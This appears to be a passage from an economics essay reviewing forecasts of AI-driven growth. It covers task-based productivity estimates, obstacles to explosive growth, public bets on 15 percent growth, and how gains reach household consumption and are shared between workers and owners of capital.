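The close match depends heavily on how the eight tasks are converted into a share of all work. Six of the eight tasks count as 71 percent of cognitive work, but the median survey respondent in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to handle only 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030. With the other median answers unchanged, replacing 71 with 27 lowers the TFP gain in the simple formula from 4.6 to 1.8 percent. Respondents may be underestimating the threat to their own jobs, or they may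 know their own jobs better than they know a list of other people's tasks.

### Why research adds so little by 2030

AI speeds up research in this model, but the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.2 percent larger in the substantial scenario, and 0.6 percent larger in the extreme one, than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this surprising.

Research receives a fixed share of GDP, with or without AI, so when AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, the research budget is also 5 percent larger. This raises the growth rate of ideas by 5 percent, for instance from 1.00 to 1.05 percent a year. Diminishing returns then gradually eliminate this increase (β is 2.86 in the model's units, which corresponds to the economy-wide 3.1), and most of the extra ideas take decades to arrive.

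The model assumes that research uses the same mix of work as the rest of the economy. If research is more cognitive than that, AI should cut its costs by more. If it were entirely cognitive, each dollar would buy up to 47 percent more research in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of cognitive work at less than half the cost. Together with the larger budget, this would nearly double research effort by 2030. The stock of ideas would still be only about 2 percent above its no-AI path by then, because the extra effort would have had little time to accumulate.

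The more important omission is that new ideas don't improve AI in the model. Korinek and colleagues set the path of savings per task in advance, so that path must already include any effect of AI on its own development. Without feedback from new ideas to AI, the model cannot meet the condition for explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues derived, however capable AI becomes. Korinek is an author of both papers, and he and his colleagues describe the research effects in this one as likely a lower bound.

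### How far the multiplication can be trusted

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. At σ = 0.5, tasks that become cheaper take up a smaller share of spending, so the exact figure for the worked example is 0.029 instead of 0.032. For the extreme scenario it is 0.122 instead of 0.144. These errors are small compared with the nineteenfold difference between the modest and extreme TFP gains, so for forecasts to 2030 the inputs need far more scrutiny than the theorem.

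The approximation fails badly when cost savings are very large. It measures savings in logarithms, so as a cost falls towards zero, both the saving and the predicted gain grow without limit. By the exact formula, making 12 percent of human work completely free raises TFP by only about 16 percent.

New products are harder to account for, because the formula weights each task by what people spend on it today, and something nobody buys yet has a weight of zero. If AI tutors became so cheap that millions of families who had never paid for a tutor used one, the formula would count only the saving to families who already paid for one. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* also holds the structure of tasks fixed, and notes that innovations that change how firms produce things could make the true gains substantially higher. Korinek and colleagues let new human tasks appear, but these only replace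 some of the work that people lose and add no new kind of product to the economy. Their model also leaves out the value of what people do with AI at home, most of which lies outside GDP.

The scenarios also leave out robotics. AI does not directly affect the 38 percent of workers outside cognitive occupations in any of them, and machines that were already doing a task before 2024 do not get better at it. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they cannot assume that physical work will stay unaffected for longer.

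Other omissions could make the estimates too high. In the model, lost wages never reduce spending enough to cause a recession, and displaced workers who change occupations earn the full wage of the new occupation right away. Aghion and Bunel worry that the few large companies that control data and computing power will keep out competitors, as they think happened after the computer boom.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap between low and high forecasts to three questions: what work AI can automate, how far friction limits its use, and whether it can automate innovation. The first two are inputs to the multiplication, and evidence on them is accumulating. But the 2030 values for the share of tasks affected, even in the extreme scenario, lie within the range of feasibility that Eloundou and colleagues published by 2024, when AI could do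 much less than it can now. The method has no input for the third question, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over research soon can use it for little beyond estimating what AI would add without automating research.

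## What could slow growth even if AI can do the work

Even if AI can already do the work, it takes time for firms to reorganise, for suppliers to build the machines, and for people to buy the output. Task-based forecasts cover all of this with a single number for how much of its potential AI reaches.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they expect the effect on economic growth to take time. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about growth later this century.

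A baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth is hardly pessimistic, since it would roughly double incomes in 15 years. Growth also can't speed up immediately. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must average 6.1 percent over the next ten for incomes to double by year 15.

Moll and Imas don't claim that theory forbids double-digit growth. They show that a version of the Solow model produces it with innocuous-looking numbers. Their objection is that five assumptions all need to hold:

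1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology advances explosively.

This list is somewhat stricter than the models require. In the Y = AK economy, for example, cheap machine workers can produce 25 percent growth without any progress in research. The five assumptions also tend to hold or fail together, so it would be a mistake to multiply their separate probabilities. Fast adoption of AI, for instance, gives firms more reason to invest. The assumptions about spending and research concern weak links and the research loop, while the other three concern what happens between an invention and its use.

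### How quickly firms change

Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that explosive growth requires frictionless adoption, with businesses switching to new methods immediately and data centres getting permits without delay. The paper gives historical examples of slower adoption. Electricity began to replace steam power in the 1890s, overtook it around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt started using tractors in the 1920s, but the Corn Belt took another 20 years to adopt them widely. Automatic telephone switchboards took nearly a century to replace manual ones.

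Slow adoption spreads a given gain over more years. Suppose AI eventually doubles output per person, and its use follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. For growth to reach 15 percent in its best year, including the usual 2 percent, use would have to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in about six years. If AI eventually quadrupled output, the climb could take about thirteen years. If the climb took fifty years, about as long as the whole switch to electricity, a doubling would add only 1.5 percentage points to growth in the best year.

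AI could spread faster than electricity did, because firms already have the computers and networks to run it, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of its own installation. Moll and Imas resist comparing AI to a million new workers suddenly joining the economy. They have a point, because AI systems often don't fit into existing jobs, contracts and liability rules the way a new employee does.

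So far, firms seem to be limiting AI adoption more than the technology is. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists said this to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve, and described the use of AI as "wide but shallow". Shallow use might mean that firms are slow to reorganise, or that the AI they have bought cannot yet do whole jobs. The second explanation gives less support to a forecast of slow growth, because once AI can do whole jobs, new firms could build themselves around it from the start, with nothing to reorganise.

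### Building the machines

To do people's work, AI needs chips, power plants and often robots. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Ho, 2026) argues that people who debate the future of AI should think harder about what it takes to build things.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) supposes that free robots or AIs replace every worker. Growth then depends on how fast the existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. Machinery requires steel and electronics, and steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity, so a delay in one industry holds up the others. A revision in May 2026 made the robot and computing sectors more realistic, which moderately lowered the estimated growth rates.

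Construction time can be added to the Y = AK model. Let T be the average number of years between paying for a machine and having it at work. In the simplest case, the growth rate g satisfies

g = sA / (1 + gT) − δ

where s is the saving rate, A is output per unit of capital and δ is depreciation. The machines that start work today come from past spending, and in a fast-growing economy past spending was much smaller than today's. With s = 0.3, A = 1.0 and δ = 0.05, growth is 25 percent a year if machines appear at once. An average delay of one year lowers it to 20 percent, two years to 17 percent and four years to 14 percent.

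Erdil and Besiroglu also tested delays in investment and found that they slowed growth only slightly. The reduction is larger in this example, where a two-year delay cuts growth by nearly a third, but their conclusion that machines could sustain very fast growth still holds.

Computing capacity has been growing much faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But a small industry can grow this fast by drawing workers, electricity and materials from the rest of the economy, and fewer of these remain available as the industry gets larger.

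In GATE, a model that Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, spending on computing increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand quickly than slowly. In a real economy, a rush to build data centres bids up electricians' wages.

Growth in GATE is still very fast. Epoch AI reports that, with the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The researchers were surprised to see such large effects so far from full automation.

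These results must depend heavily on the speed of automation. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, the formula for infinite productivity implies that output rises by 43 percent when tasks that make up 30 percent of costs become free. That gain amounts to about 20 percent a year if it is spread over two years, but only 1.8 percent a year if it is spread over twenty. An investment boom can add to growth while it lasts, but if GATE's mechanics are right and adoption takes decades, growth should still be far below 20 percent when AI reaches 30 percent of tasks.

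### Who would buy the output

If AI takes over most jobs, workers lose the wages they now use to buy most of what firms sell. Imas examines this concern in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay in the newsletter Ghosts of Electricity.

In the essay's example, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners of capital spend 20 cents. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so on average people spend 62 cents of each dollar. They also spend a baseline amount of 38 whatever their income. Firms produce only what people buy, which means that

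Y = 38 + 0.62Y

and output Y is 100. AI then cuts labour's share to 5 percent, and average spending falls to 23.5 cents per dollar. Goods become 30 percent cheaper, but the baseline rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52, even though the machines could produce far more than before.

The baseline would have to double to prevent any fall in output. If labour's share fell only to 45 percent, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, a 28 percent rise would be enough.

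The outcome depends on what happens to the owners' savings. The simple version of the model ignores investment. When Imas adds it, investment must exceed half of output to keep output at 100, compared with 15 percent before AI. Lower interest rates would normally encourage firms to invest more, but rates may not be able to fall far enough, in which case output drops to about 37.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues requires investing about half of output, far more than an ordinary economy invests. During a rapid build-out, the high savings of rich owners could fund this investment. Growth could slow later if investors start to doubt that there will be enough demand for what the new machines produce.

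Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, because labour's share is likely to fall gradually and people have always found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments could also give everyone a stake in capital, through something like Alaska's Permanent Fund. But weak demand could still push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. This seems about right, so taxes and transfers may affect how fast an automated economy grows as well as who benefits.

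### Losses from cyberattacks

Attacks that destroy equipment or data act like faster depreciation. In the growth formula sA − δ, losing an additional 1 percent of the capital stock each year lowers growth by one percentage point.

Attacks that merely interrupt work reduce the level of output, but they reduce its growth only while the share of output lost keeps rising. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year. For attacks to hold growth to 10 percent for five years, losses would have to rise from zero to 20 percent of output. Losses that large would be extraordinary, and firms would surely change how they use AI long before then.

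Fear of attacks could therefore slow growth more than the attacks do. A bank or an electricity company may refuse to give AI agents access to its most important systems, even if the agents could do the work well. In that case, cyber risk slows growth mainly by slowing adoption, so it is less of a separate obstacle than Moll and Imas's list suggests.

### The objections of 2023

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth. They judged several, including limits on land and energy, too weak to be decisive. Epoch AI's summary of the review lists three stronger ones: regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of aligning AI (getting it to act as its users intend).

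Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, since the computing it requires is hard to hide. Strict copyright law could also limit the data available for training. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the economic and strategic rewards of AI give governments a strong reason to permit it. Training also gets cheaper over time, so more groups could do it, and stopping them all would require lasting global coordination.

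This is a good reply to the idea that regulation could stop AI from being built, but it is less convincing about rules on how AI is used. A country can require a human doctor to sign prescriptions without any other country's cooperation, and professional groups have strong reasons to defend such rules. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, Kenneth Judd of Stanford suggested that AI may widen differences in income, and that this could also lead to policies that slow progress.

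Automation could be slow if AI that can do everything needs far more computing than AI that begins to affect the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu put the largest plausible gap at ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten billion. They expect better hardware and more efficient methods to close it in under forty years, which would be fast enough for highly accelerated growth. If computing kept growing at its recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, that growth alone would close the gap in 25 years.

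This reply looks stronger than it did in 2023 because AI has advanced so quickly. But it is about how long AI takes to become capable, and Moll and Imas are worried about the period after that. Erdil and Besiroglu also did not think explosive growth was close. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they argued that artificial general intelligence was still three decades away.

Alignment limits growth if people have to supervise AI. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if it kept, say, 25 percent of tasks from being automated and those tasks were a bottleneck. The formula for infinite productivity, applied to the other tasks, gives a 1.8-fold rise in output if σ is 0.3 and a fourfold rise if σ is 0.5, before counting any workers who move into supervision. A fourfold rise averages 15 percent a year over a decade and 32 percent a year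 over five years, so a short burst of explosive growth is still possible.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, responded that the review is useful as a thought experiment but limited in its method. The objection has some force, because the models are reliable only if no factor they omit becomes important at 30 percent growth. But this is a reason to be less confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of it happening by 2100 at only about even.

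### From 3 percent a year to annual doubling

People who work in AI expect much more growth than most economists do. The table lists some of their forecasts and what each rate would mean if it lasted ten years. Moll and Imas collected the first three. The economist Gad Levanon's forecast comes from EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

| Forecast | Growth per year | Output after ten years (now = 1) |
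|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic: "economic doublings" in the 2030s | 100% | 1,024 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 30% or more | 14 or more |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 2.6–4.0 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline for 10–15 years | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 |
| Gad Levanon, to 2031, without a recession | 3–4% | 1.3–1.5 |

The 100 percent figure is Moll and Imas's reading of Douglas, who may not have meant a doubling every year. Growth of only 15 percent a year would produce two doublings in a decade. In addition, Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe what AI could do, while Levanon gives an expected average, so the gap in the table probably exaggerates the disagreement.

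EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions. GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so the 49 percent growth over six years in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would bring it to almost the same level. The article also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

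Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests instead that the two groups start from different beliefs about the world. It reports that they remained far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground.

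A debate in Asterisk, *The Great Inflection?*, gives examples of such starting beliefs. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. Clancy, whom Rinehart quotes, pointed out that ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. Besiroglu replied that growth has sped up before, so another acceleration would be something of a historical norm, and that many countries have grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing technology, while the leading economies would have to invent theirs.

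### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the participants agreed to in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win.

| Pair | Pays if growth reaches 15% | Pays if it does not |
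|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moll | Moll, $40,000 | MacAskill, $10,000 |
| Samuel Albanie and Ho | Ho, $100,000 | Albanie, $25,000 |
| Tom Cohen and Ho | Ho, $100,000 | Cohen, $25,000 |

At these odds, the bet breaks even when the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) supports Moll's side.

The terms compare each quarter with the highest level that GDP per person had reached by a year earlier. If an economy fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 100, the 18 percent growth would not count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. If growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the participants wait for BEA's third estimate. They might need that rule, because total GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which is about 15 percent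 per person.

EconoTimes reported different terms in November, with Moll standing to lose $80,000 or win $20,000. It also put Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's, though neither appears in the August terms. The odds are the same, so the participants may have added to the bet after August.

An earlier bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, also had odds of four to one. Barnett wins if, by 2043, world output or energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. They set the stakes in shares of an index fund, while Moll's bet uses dollars adjusted for consumer prices. Using dollars may favour Moll's side slightly, because $40,000 would mean less to a winner if everyone had suddenly become much richer.

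The bet will not settle whether Moll and Imas are right. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win, but the claim that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely would look badly wrong. MacAskill could also win without living standards improving much, because a boom in building data centres and robot factories raises GDP even if households don't consume more.

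## From output to consumption

Households gain from a boom in data centres and robot factories only once the machines produce something households use. Even then, much of the gain may go to the few households that own the machines. But some of what people get from AI is free, so it never appears in the consumption statistics.

### The arithmetic of an investment boom

Suppose an economy consumes or invests everything it produces. If output rises from 100 to 140 in four years, or 8.8 percent a year, while investment rises from 20 to 35 percent of output, consumption rises from 80 to 91, or 3.3 percent a year.

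The general rule is

new C / old C = (new Y / old Y) × (1 − new investment share) / (1 − old investment share)

which here is 1.40 × 0.65/0.80 = 1.1375. If the investment share had climbed to 43 percent, households would have gained nothing from a 40 percent larger economy.

Output and consumption grow at different rates only while the investment share is changing. If the share stays at 35 percent, consumption grows as fast as output. Suppose instead that the boom ends and, over the next four years, output grows by only 2 percent a year while investment falls back to 20 percent of output. Consumption then rises from 91 to 121, or 7.4 percent a year. Households would see their fastest gains after GDP growth had slowed, provided that the new machines turned out to be worth building.

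### The Euler equation

In most growth models, households choose how much to save, and the Euler equation describes their choice. A household that consumes one unit less this year can save it at the real interest rate r and consume 1 + r units more next year. People value satisfaction next year less than satisfaction now, which makes saving less attractive. The yearly rate of this impatience is z.

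How much a household already consumes matters too, because an extra meal is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c^θ, where c is consumption and θ measures aversion to uneven consumption. With θ = 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter of what it was.

A household is saving the right amount when shifting one more unit to next year would make it neither better nor worse off:

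1/c₀^θ = (1 + r)/(1 + z) × 1/c₁^θ

Here c₀ is consumption this year and c₁ is consumption next year. Rearranging gives

(c₁/c₀)^θ = (1 + r)/(1 + z)

and for small rates this is approximately

consumption growth = (r − z)/θ

Consumption growth equals the real interest rate (r) minus impatience (z), all divided by the aversion to uneven consumption (θ). If r is 5 percent, z is 1 percent and θ is 2, households plan for consumption to grow by 2 percent a year. They would plan for 10 percent growth only if r were about 21 percent, so some economists look to bond yields for signs of explosive growth.

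### Less now, more later

The Euler equation determines how fast consumption grows but not its starting level. That level depends on what households can afford over their lifetimes, and automation can lower it.

Suppose an economy has capital worth 333 and produces 100 a year, of which a third goes to capital and two thirds to wages. Each year 5 percent of the capital wears out, and replacing it takes 17 units of output. Households consume the other 83. After wear, capital earns 5 percent a year, equal to z, so consumption stays constant.

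If machine workers become available at a price where capital earns 8 percent no matter how much people accumulate, firms turn a little over a fifth of their equipment into machine workers. Output rises at once, but only by 2 percent, and wages fall by 12 percent. Saving now earns a much higher return, so households cut their consumption to invest.

| Aversion to uneven consumption (θ) | Consumption at first (83 before) | Growth per year | Years to regain the old level | Consumption after 50 years |
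|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3% | 15 | 239 |
| 2 | 69 | 1.5% | 12 | 146 |
| 4 | 77 | 0.75% | 10 | 112 |

With θ = 2, consumption drops by 17 percent and takes 12 years to recover, though after 50 years it is 76 percent higher than it would have been. Automation would have to raise output immediately by about 19 percent, instead of 2 percent, to prevent the initial drop.

A real economy would change more gradually and could borrow abroad, so a sudden fall of 17 percent is unlikely. But some fall is plausible whenever AI is expected to bring large returns on new capital and adds little to output today.

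If machines also keep improving, the return on capital keeps rising, and so does consumption growth. A higher interest rate may make people save more or less, but Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop this acceleration if θ stays below some fixed limit. People would prevent it only if they almost stopped caring about further consumption as they got richer.

### When the average rises and most people's consumption does not

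The example treats the whole country as one household that owns all the capital and earns all the wages. Many real households own very little capital, so higher returns on it cannot make up for a fall in their wages.

Suppose the richest tenth of households account for 40 percent of consumption, and over five years their consumption rises by 30 percent while everyone else's falls by 2 percent. Total consumption then grows by 10.8 percent, or about 2 percent a year. The national average would look ordinary even though nine in ten households were consuming less.

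Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, explain how automation could cause such a split. In the textbook model, a higher return on capital is temporary. People respond by saving more, and the added capital pushes the return back down to its original level, so the whole productivity gain ends up in wages.

In their model, families also lose fortunes from time to time, for instance because a business fails or an heir spends everything. Other households must then build up wealth from nothing, and they do so only if the return exceeds their impatience. In an economy without other sources of growth, the long-run return is

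r = z + p × θ × capital's share of income, net of wear

where p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune. Automation raises capital's share, so it raises the return permanently.

This matters for wages because any productivity gain has to go to somebody. In percentage changes,

TFP gain = labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the cost of using capital

If capital receives about 35 percent of income and automation raises TFP by 2.5 percent, wages fall if the cost of using capital rises by more than about 7 percent. A 7 percent rise in that cost is equivalent to an increase of less than one percentage point in the return on capital.

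Moll and colleagues illustrate this with automation large enough to match the rise in the US capital share from 34.5 percent in 1980 to 43 percent in 2014. They assume that machines do the newly automated tasks 30 percent more cheaply than people did. Output ends up 11 percent higher, and the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. Total consumption rises by less than output, about 8 percent by my arithmetic, because the economy needs 15 percent more capital per unit of output. A household that lives on an average wage gets none of this increase, because the average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 than it would have been without this automation, and still 1 percent lower in the long run.

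The mechanism seems sound, but automation has probably had a smaller effect over the past forty years than the calibration suggests. The calibration attributes the entire rise in the capital share to automation, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise came from housing and from firms charging higher markups. Interest rates on government bonds have also fallen since 1980, which seems to contradict a theory of rising returns. Moll and colleagues reply that the relevant return is the one on everything investors own, which they estimate rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. The reply is reasonable, though greater market power could also have raised that return.

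### Scarce machines and plentiful machines

Wages are most at risk while machines are scarce. Korinek and colleagues describe an extreme scenario for 2030 in which owners of capital collect nearly all the extra income, but they argue that in the long run firms can always build more machines, and the gain passes to workers. Moll and colleagues are less optimistic about the long run, because in their model capital never becomes plentiful enough to bring its return all the way down.

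An ageing population may help workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026), AI raises the return on capital, while longer lives lower it because people save more for retirement. The extra saving eventually raises wages, but households must first consume less.

Plentiful machines raise wages only if people still have useful work to do. In Nordhaus's simulation, machines are imperfect substitutes for people, so wages rise. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are perfect substitutes, adding more of them has no effect on wages, which then grow only as fast as workers' own productivity.

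Wages can also fall because machine workers compete with people for equipment. This happened in the 333-unit economy, where the switch to machine workers left each person with about a third less equipment. In a similar model by Trammell and Korinek, robots produce goods without any other equipment. With a capital exponent of one third, wages rise only if the technology that helps people improves more than half as fast as the robots. If robots improve by 10 percent a year, that technology would have to improve by more than 5 percent a year.

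Scarce land makes it harder for wages to keep rising, because each additional machine then adds less to output. If land and other natural resources receive 5 percent of income and all technical progress goes into machines, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages keep rising only if the elasticity of substitution σ between machines and people is below 20. That limit is high, but machines able to do every job as well as people would exceed it.

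Even a rising average wage would not show that workers as a group were consuming more, because the average leaves out people who have lost their jobs. Edhan and Hellman find that total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs are left for people, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

### Who owns the machines

If income moves from wages to capital, household consumption depends on who owns the capital. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. Their explanation is that everyone has exactly one brain, while people can accumulate and inherit capital without limit.

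Growiec and colleagues conclude that governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing capital, or could give everybody a stake in capital directly. The sums need not be enormous. In the example where nine in ten households lost 2 percent, a tenth of the richest group's gain would have covered the whole loss.

Automation can even lower total consumption. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar 2026), households differ in skill and wealth and cannot insure themselves against losing their skilled jobs. Firms automate to cut wage costs, but ignore how this changes what households earn and save, and therefore how much capital the economy has in the long run.

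The model has two main scenarios. In the adverse one, firms automate enough to cut low-skilled paid work by about 80 percent, but overall productivity rises by only 9 percent. Old equipment becomes obsolete faster, which raises depreciation from 6 to roughly 18 percent a year. Fewer people move into skilled work, and ownership is concentrated. In the long run, consumption and capital are both lower than they would be without automation. Consumption rises in the other scenario, where productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and more households own a share of the profits.

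Bayraktar calls the adverse scenario a stress test. It triples depreciation, which is severe because the economy must then spend far more of its output replacing machines. Consumption rises substantially if the only change is that AI helps people move up into skilled work instead of holding them back. A rough comparison with US data on AI adoption, investment, share ownership and spending habits places the US near the boundary between the scenarios. The comparison relies on indirect measures, so I would conclude from it only that ownership and retraining could decide whether households gain.

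### The value of free AI

People spend nothing on a free chatbot, so it adds nothing to recorded consumption, however useful it is. Consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it, includes this value.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of AI chatbots to their users by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

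| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates these results, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up $67 billion over the year. That increase is about a third of a percent of American consumption, so counting it would have added about a third of a percentage point to that year's consumption growth, which is noticeable when growth is usually about 2 percent. But the value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest growth in the total came from new users.

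These totals depend on a minority of users who value chatbots highly. Half of the users in March 2026 valued them at less than $11.48 a month, and this half accounts for under 5 percent of the total. The average would be higher without the $500 limit, since 12 percent of people refused even that offer. However, the offers were hypothetical, and it is easier to turn down an imaginary $500 than a real one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias probably affected every survey equally, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level.

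Official figures may also include some of the value already. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, and if it helps them earn more, their higher pay shows up in recorded income and spending. Another part of the value may be temporary. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low to expand, in which case investors are paying for some of what users enjoy.

The hardest problem is that consumer surplus and recorded consumption measure different things. Official statistics value bread at its price, though hungry people would pay far more for it. Adding the full value of chatbots to the market price of everything else therefore exaggerates the importance of chatbots. The estimate is good evidence that households get something valuable that the accounts omit, but it cannot be added directly to consumption growth.

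### AI at home

GDP excludes much household work. BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* track unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare in a separate account. If a family stops paying $200 for help with its taxes and uses a free chatbot instead, it can spend the $200 on something else. Recorded spending then stays the same, but the family has its tax return and $200 worth of other goods.

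Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. People who adopt ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used each household's 2021 browsing to predict which households would find ChatGPT useful, then compared households using those predictions. Adoption greatly increased time on leisure sites but did not change time on productive tasks, such as education and job searches. The researchers infer that ChatGPT made those tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

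That range is much higher than most estimates from workplaces, and it depends heavily on a model. The data record how long people spent online but not what they accomplished, so Blank and colleagues infer efficiency from an estimate of how much longer people would normally have spent on productive tasks when their total browsing increased. Time on productive tasks did not fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have come from time outside the data, such as time on phones or away from screens. The estimated increase in leisure browsing is also more than fourfold, which seems too large to be the effect of a chatbot alone.

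Their evidence on ChatGPT adoption is more direct. Younger and richer households adopted it faster, and the gap widened over time. But among people who already use AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that income is only weakly related to how much they value it. So the poor may benefit less mainly because fewer of them use AI.

### New and better products

If a chatbot subscription stays at $20 a month while the chatbot becomes twice as good, households get more for their money. Statisticians record this as growth only if they treat the improvement as a fall in price. New products are even harder to measure because they have no earlier price to compare with.

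The choice of method makes a large difference for AI. Wabenga Yango cites estimates by Anton Korinek and a co-author that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by more than 2,000 percent. These estimates imply that the price of a given amount of AI fell by almost 90 percent a year.

So far this could have only a small effect on total consumption, because households spend little on AI directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put consumer spending on generative AI at $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, less than 0.1 percent of American consumption. Even if all of that spending were American and statisticians had missed the entire fall in price, they would have understated consumption growth by only about 0.15 percentage points. Consuming 21 times as much AI also makes people less than 21 times better off. The average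 value that users put on their chatbots rose by 27 percent between July 2025 and March 2026.

Falling prices help some households more than others. Arvai and Mann (2026), in *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age*, find that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on digitally produced goods, which have become cheaper relative to other goods. If AI continues this pattern, a single national price index will overstate the gains of poorer households.

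Web search, online maps and video calls gave people large benefits that never entered the consumption figures, so past growth was higher than recorded too. Showing that AI has sped up consumption growth in this wider sense would require evidence that its uncounted benefits are growing faster than those of earlier free services did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first surveyed AI users in December 2024, when the median user would have given up chatbots for a month for 52 cents.

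## How much past automation added to growth

Machines have been taking over human work for 200 years, but it is hard to know how much economies would have grown without them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP growth in US private business since 1950 would have been 87 percent lower if machines had taken over no new tasks since then. Research on robots and computers gives much smaller numbers, partly because it measures different things.

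### Seventy years of American business

Jones and Tonetti use official statistics on output, hours, capital and income shares. The series for private business runs from 1950 to 2023, the one for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and those for four other industries from 1987 to 2017. TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year, which they divide into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × gap

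The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus progress from other sources, such as better products. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Only the tasks that machines do benefit from the gap, so it adds to growth in proportion to capital's share of income.

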